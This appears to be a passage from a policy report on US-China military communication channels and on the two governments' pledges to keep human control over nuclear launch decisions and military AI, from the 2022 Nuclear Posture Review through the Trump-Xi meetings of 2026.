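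A Chinese commander would have reason to doubt that message, because a software fault is a convenient excuse for a deliberate provocation. He might believe it if the vessel stopped when the Americans said it would, or if they had been truthful about an earlier accident. Regular contact gives commanders a chance to build such a record. Paparo made a similar point to Wu Yanan during their call, saying that such talks "clarify intent" and reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024).

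Different parts of the channel would matter at different times. In the first minutes, the frigates would depend on radio contact with any crewed American ship nearby. Within hours, a call between regional commanders might settle the matter, if both answered. Weeks later, the officers who meet about safety at sea could review the vessel's track and agree on a signal for an uncrewed ship that has lost control.

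Cao Yanzhong, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, told Global Times that high-level meetings can constrain frontline forces when they come into contact. A captain who hears that relations have improved may give the other side more room, but an autonomous vessel will keep the same distance unless someone changes its instructions. For meetings to have the same effect as autonomous ships and aircraft become more common, the two militaries would have to discuss how these systems behave. Nothing in the 2024 readouts suggests that they did.

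### Doubts about the talks

Many experts expected little from Austin's diplomacy. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, predicted "an exchange of talking points" in Singapore, although she thought the meeting itself was good, Federal Times reported. One of Austin's officials said no meeting would change China's place as the Pentagon's main long-term competitor.

The suspensions are a more serious problem. In the imaginary case, the channel is most valuable when each side already suspects the other, for example after an arms sale to Taiwan, but Beijing has refused to talk at those times. It also took ten months to arrange one commanders' call, which suggests that neither side could count on reaching the other at short notice.

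There is some evidence that contact changed behavior at sea and in the air. Federal Times reported that Chinese forces stopped what the Pentagon called "unsafe and unprofessional" intercepts of American and allied forces after the Woodside summit. The presidents deserve more credit for this than Austin, who had not yet spoken to Dong. The improvement was only partial. In September 2024, Paparo complained to Wu Yanan about recent unsafe encounters with American allies.

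The channel continued after Austin left office. Chase led the 17th and 18th rounds of policy talks in 2024, and Alvaro Smith, who took over Chase's responsibilities for China, hosted the 19th in December 2025. In July 2026, in the U.S. Department of War's *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, Smith said that the Pentagon under Hegseth was repairing a "once-broken" channel, which overstates the break. He also wanted contact to continue "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", which was essentially Austin's argument.

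Hegseth has linked the Pentagon to talks on AI more openly than Austin did. In Singapore in May 2026, he was asked whether he had seen progress on AI guardrails during a visit to Beijing. He said there had been "good productive conversations", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Holds a Press Availability*. He did not say whether he had personally discussed the subject with Dong.

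Even so, talks on AI and contact between the two militaries have remained largely separate. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing for another round intended to create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Defense officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November in a working group on crisis communications, the kind of group Austin had welcomed in Singapore. They discussed additional ways to reach each other quickly, but the Pentagon's account, carried in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), does not mention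 AI.

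## What did Biden and Xi affirm about AI and nuclear weapons, and what has followed?

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, four days before Dong refused to see Austin in Laos. According to the White House readout, the two presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence is in the middle of a paragraph about AI, though it does not mention AI itself, and the next sentence calls for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

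China's account of the meeting included an almost identical sentence. China had never made such a statement before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was an important first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk. American officials did not think either country was about to hand launch decisions to AI, so he did not present it as an emergency measure.

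### The Pentagon's promise of 2022

The U.S. position in the Lima affirmation came from a policy Austin's department had published two years earlier. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of nuclear strategy, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the steps for telling the president what is happening, such as judging whether radar has detected real missiles, and "executing" covers carrying out the president's order.

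The promise comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorized launches. The Pentagon first explains that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that redundant sensors give it high confidence of detecting and characterizing an attack, and that US forces can absorb a first attack and still respond. The United States can launch while enemy missiles are in flight, but it does not rely on doing so. According to the review, the president would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios.

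American reluctance to automate these steps predated Austin's tenure. In 2019 Shanahan, the first director of the Joint AI Center, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. Under Austin, the Pentagon turned that caution into a written commitment. Austin was responsible for the plans it covered, because the secretary of defense reviews and approves all nuclear plans. The published accounts of his talks with Dong do not mention him asking China to make the same commitment.

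Other officials asked China and Russia to make the commitment. France and Britain had joined the United States in a similar pledge in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In June 2023 Sullivan proposed that all five nuclear powers recognized by that treaty, including China and Russia, make the commitment together. Press reports before the Woodside summit that November predicted a pledge by Biden and Xi, but they made none. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to follow the three Western powers. China did so in part at Lima. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable pledge.

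Biden also extended the rule beyond the Pentagon through a national security memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The framework issued with it barred national security agencies from, among other uses of AI, removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. A later president can replace such a memorandum without the approval of Congress.

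Congress wrote a narrower version into law. The annual defense act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. But it does not repeat the Pentagon's promise about actions that inform the president, and as a statement of policy it sets no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have gone further by barring federal money for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

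### Four wordings

| Text | Who accepted it | What humans must control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
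| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China | The same as in February 2023 |
| Lima affirmation, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The February 2023 clause, which the State Department dropped that November, changed the Pentagon's promise in two ways. It replaced "the President" with "sovereign decisions", which other governments could apply to their own leaders. It also replaced a human in the loop with "human control and involvement", which is somewhat more demanding because a person can be in the loop and merely approve what a machine recommends. The Seoul Blueprint repeated the clause and added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which may have made it easier for states without such weapons to accept.

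The Lima sentence keeps "human control" but leaves out informing and executing decisions. It also leaves out the decision to end a nuclear exchange, which only the 2022 review mentions. None of the four texts defines human control or bans AI from early warning or nuclear communications. The three broader texts also leave each government to decide which actions are "critical".

### A false alarm

Suppose an AI program combines data from early-warning satellites and radars. It mistakes sunlight on high clouds for the exhaust of 40 missiles and reports an attack with 97 percent confidence. The officers on duty see a clean map with 40 tracks and pass the warning up. Their president hears that the first missiles will land in 20 minutes, consults two advisers, and orders a launch, which crews confirm and carry out.

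In this case a human leader, not a machine, decided to use nuclear weapons, with advisers present, and both governments could say that they had kept the Lima affirmation. One could argue that a president acting on false information is not really in control, but the affirmation's wording doesn't require that reading. The next sentence, about prudence in military AI, does cover the warning program, but governments are asked only to consider the risks carefully.

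The Pentagon's 2022 wording also covers earlier steps that inform the president's decision. Few actions are more critical to informing the president than judging whether an attack is under way, so a person would have to take part in that judgment. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had this job on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds. He doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm.

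The broader wording would not guarantee that an officer could recognize a false alarm, as Petrov did. Officers who see only the program's map, and not the data behind it, are in the loop but have little basis for judging the warning. Automation bias makes this worse, particularly if the program has been right for years. The wording would help only if the government took it to require that officers be able to look at the raw data, compare sensors and reject the warning.

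The Lima text also doesn't specify when a human must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader could order in peacetime that a system launch them by itself if it detects nuclear explosions on home soil and loses contact with the capital. A human would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier. The Pentagon's promise would require a person to take part in carrying it out, but the Lima text has no such requirement.

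These gaps matter because militaries most want to use AI to inform decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI should help commanders process information faster but must never make the decision for them. In its annual reports on China, the Pentagon describes the country as building the means to launch a counterstrike on warning, before enemy missiles arrive. Such a force depends heavily on its sensors and gives its leaders little time to question the readings.

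### How much the affirmation was worth

China had shown little interest in reducing nuclear risks with the United States. The U.S. Department of Defense complained in 2022 that it had made little progress with Beijing despite consistent efforts, and China gave no substantive answer to the American arms control proposals of November 2023. A sentence that Xi personally approved was therefore a real gain. Other governments could quote it if a Chinese or American official later proposed to automate a launch, and officials in both countries could use it to argue against the proposal.

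The Lima affirmation also required neither government to change anything, since neither was planning to give up human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who considered the affirmation an important point of agreement but also saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. That integration is compatible with the affirmation, which does not cover systems that inform the decision, as most of these do.

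Each government published the affirmation in its own summary of a meeting, and the presidents signed no formal agreement. The lack of a treaty matters less here than it would for a limit on warheads, because a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. The undefined terms are the greater weakness. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he argues, both countries could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

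In September 2026 Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published proposals that would fill some of the gaps. Sisson proposed that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposed banning AI from attacking those systems autonomously and from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence does not cover such attacks, although one that disabled a country's warning network could lead its leaders to think a nuclear strike was coming. AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

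### What could be verified

A promise about human control is harder to check than a limit on missiles. Satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors can count the missiles in them. Human control depends on software and procedures inside each country's most secret networks. Showing a rival the code would expose its weaknesses, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. Even a full inspection of the equipment might not reveal whether an officer weighs the evidence or approves whatever the program reports.

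So strict verification is probably out of reach, but exchanges of information could still help. The 2022 review lists better understanding of each side's policies, doctrine and capabilities among the aims of talks with adversaries. Each government could describe in general terms how many people must confirm a warning before it reaches the leader, whether radar and satellite data must agree, and which tasks AI may not perform. The other side could not confirm all of this, but it could compare the description with military exercises, purchases and its own intelligence, so a false description would carry some risk of exposure.

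Officers from both countries could also work through an imaginary false alarm like the one above. They could find out that they disagree about what "control" means without revealing any code. Each government can also review its own systems. Congress had required an independent review of the safety and reliability of American nuclear weapons, command networks and warning systems, and in 2022 the Pentagon committed to commissioning one. If China did the same and both published even short summaries, each would at least know that the other had looked for failures.

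None of this would remove the main temptation to automate. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders or cut their communications may want a way to retaliate without them. Information exchanges can make such an attack seem less likely but cannot rule it out.

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. AsiaOne also reported the doubts of Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who pointed out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023. After American forces shot the balloon down, Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing declined. Freeman explained that Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Because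 a nuclear false alarm lasts minutes, the hotline would be more useful for slower incidents, such as an AI-run intrusion that one side discovers in its networks and has time to ask about.

### Trump and Xi in 2026

President Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, met Xi three times in 2026 before December. Neither government published much detail on AI or nuclear weapons from the first meeting, in Beijing in May. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* observed that Beijing's use of the phrase concerned politics and economics as much as the military balance. Trump and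 Xi also discussed AI, and by July officials were planning the first AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, had more definite results. The White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use Trump's name for AI, but China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026),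 calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

In the Chinese list, this channel is separate from military matters. The item on AI does not mention nuclear weapons or the armed forces. A statement that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible comes after the eight numbered outcomes. According to the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control, but he was speaking generally about preventing misuse.

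Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, also wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That leaves room for a pledge between two governments, like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

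Bessent's three versions are different commitments. The first might rule out autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows, while the third would permit them if a commander had ordered the operation. A nuclear launch would surely count as a major operation, so all three versions cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, the subject of the Lima statement, without naming it. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because a president who acted on a false alarm would still be involved.

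The White House seems to have published no text of the understanding. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons, and it presents the point as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Until one of them does, Bessent's interview is weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the matching sentences from Lima.

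Defense officials have no announced role in the AI dialogue. Bessent, who runs the trade talks, led the work on the incident channel before the September summit. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei at its November meeting, Newsroom America reported. The Chinese defense ministry's statement, in Xinhua's *国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), describes a discussion of how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation and carry out what the presidents had agreed, but does not mention AI. If a warning system failed, the officers in this group would probably know more about it than the officials in the AI dialogue, but nothing published shows how the two channels would connect.

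On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. But the talks would be an obvious place to ask Russia to make the pledge that China made in Lima, and to ask all three governments whether that pledge covers the warnings that reach their leaders. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
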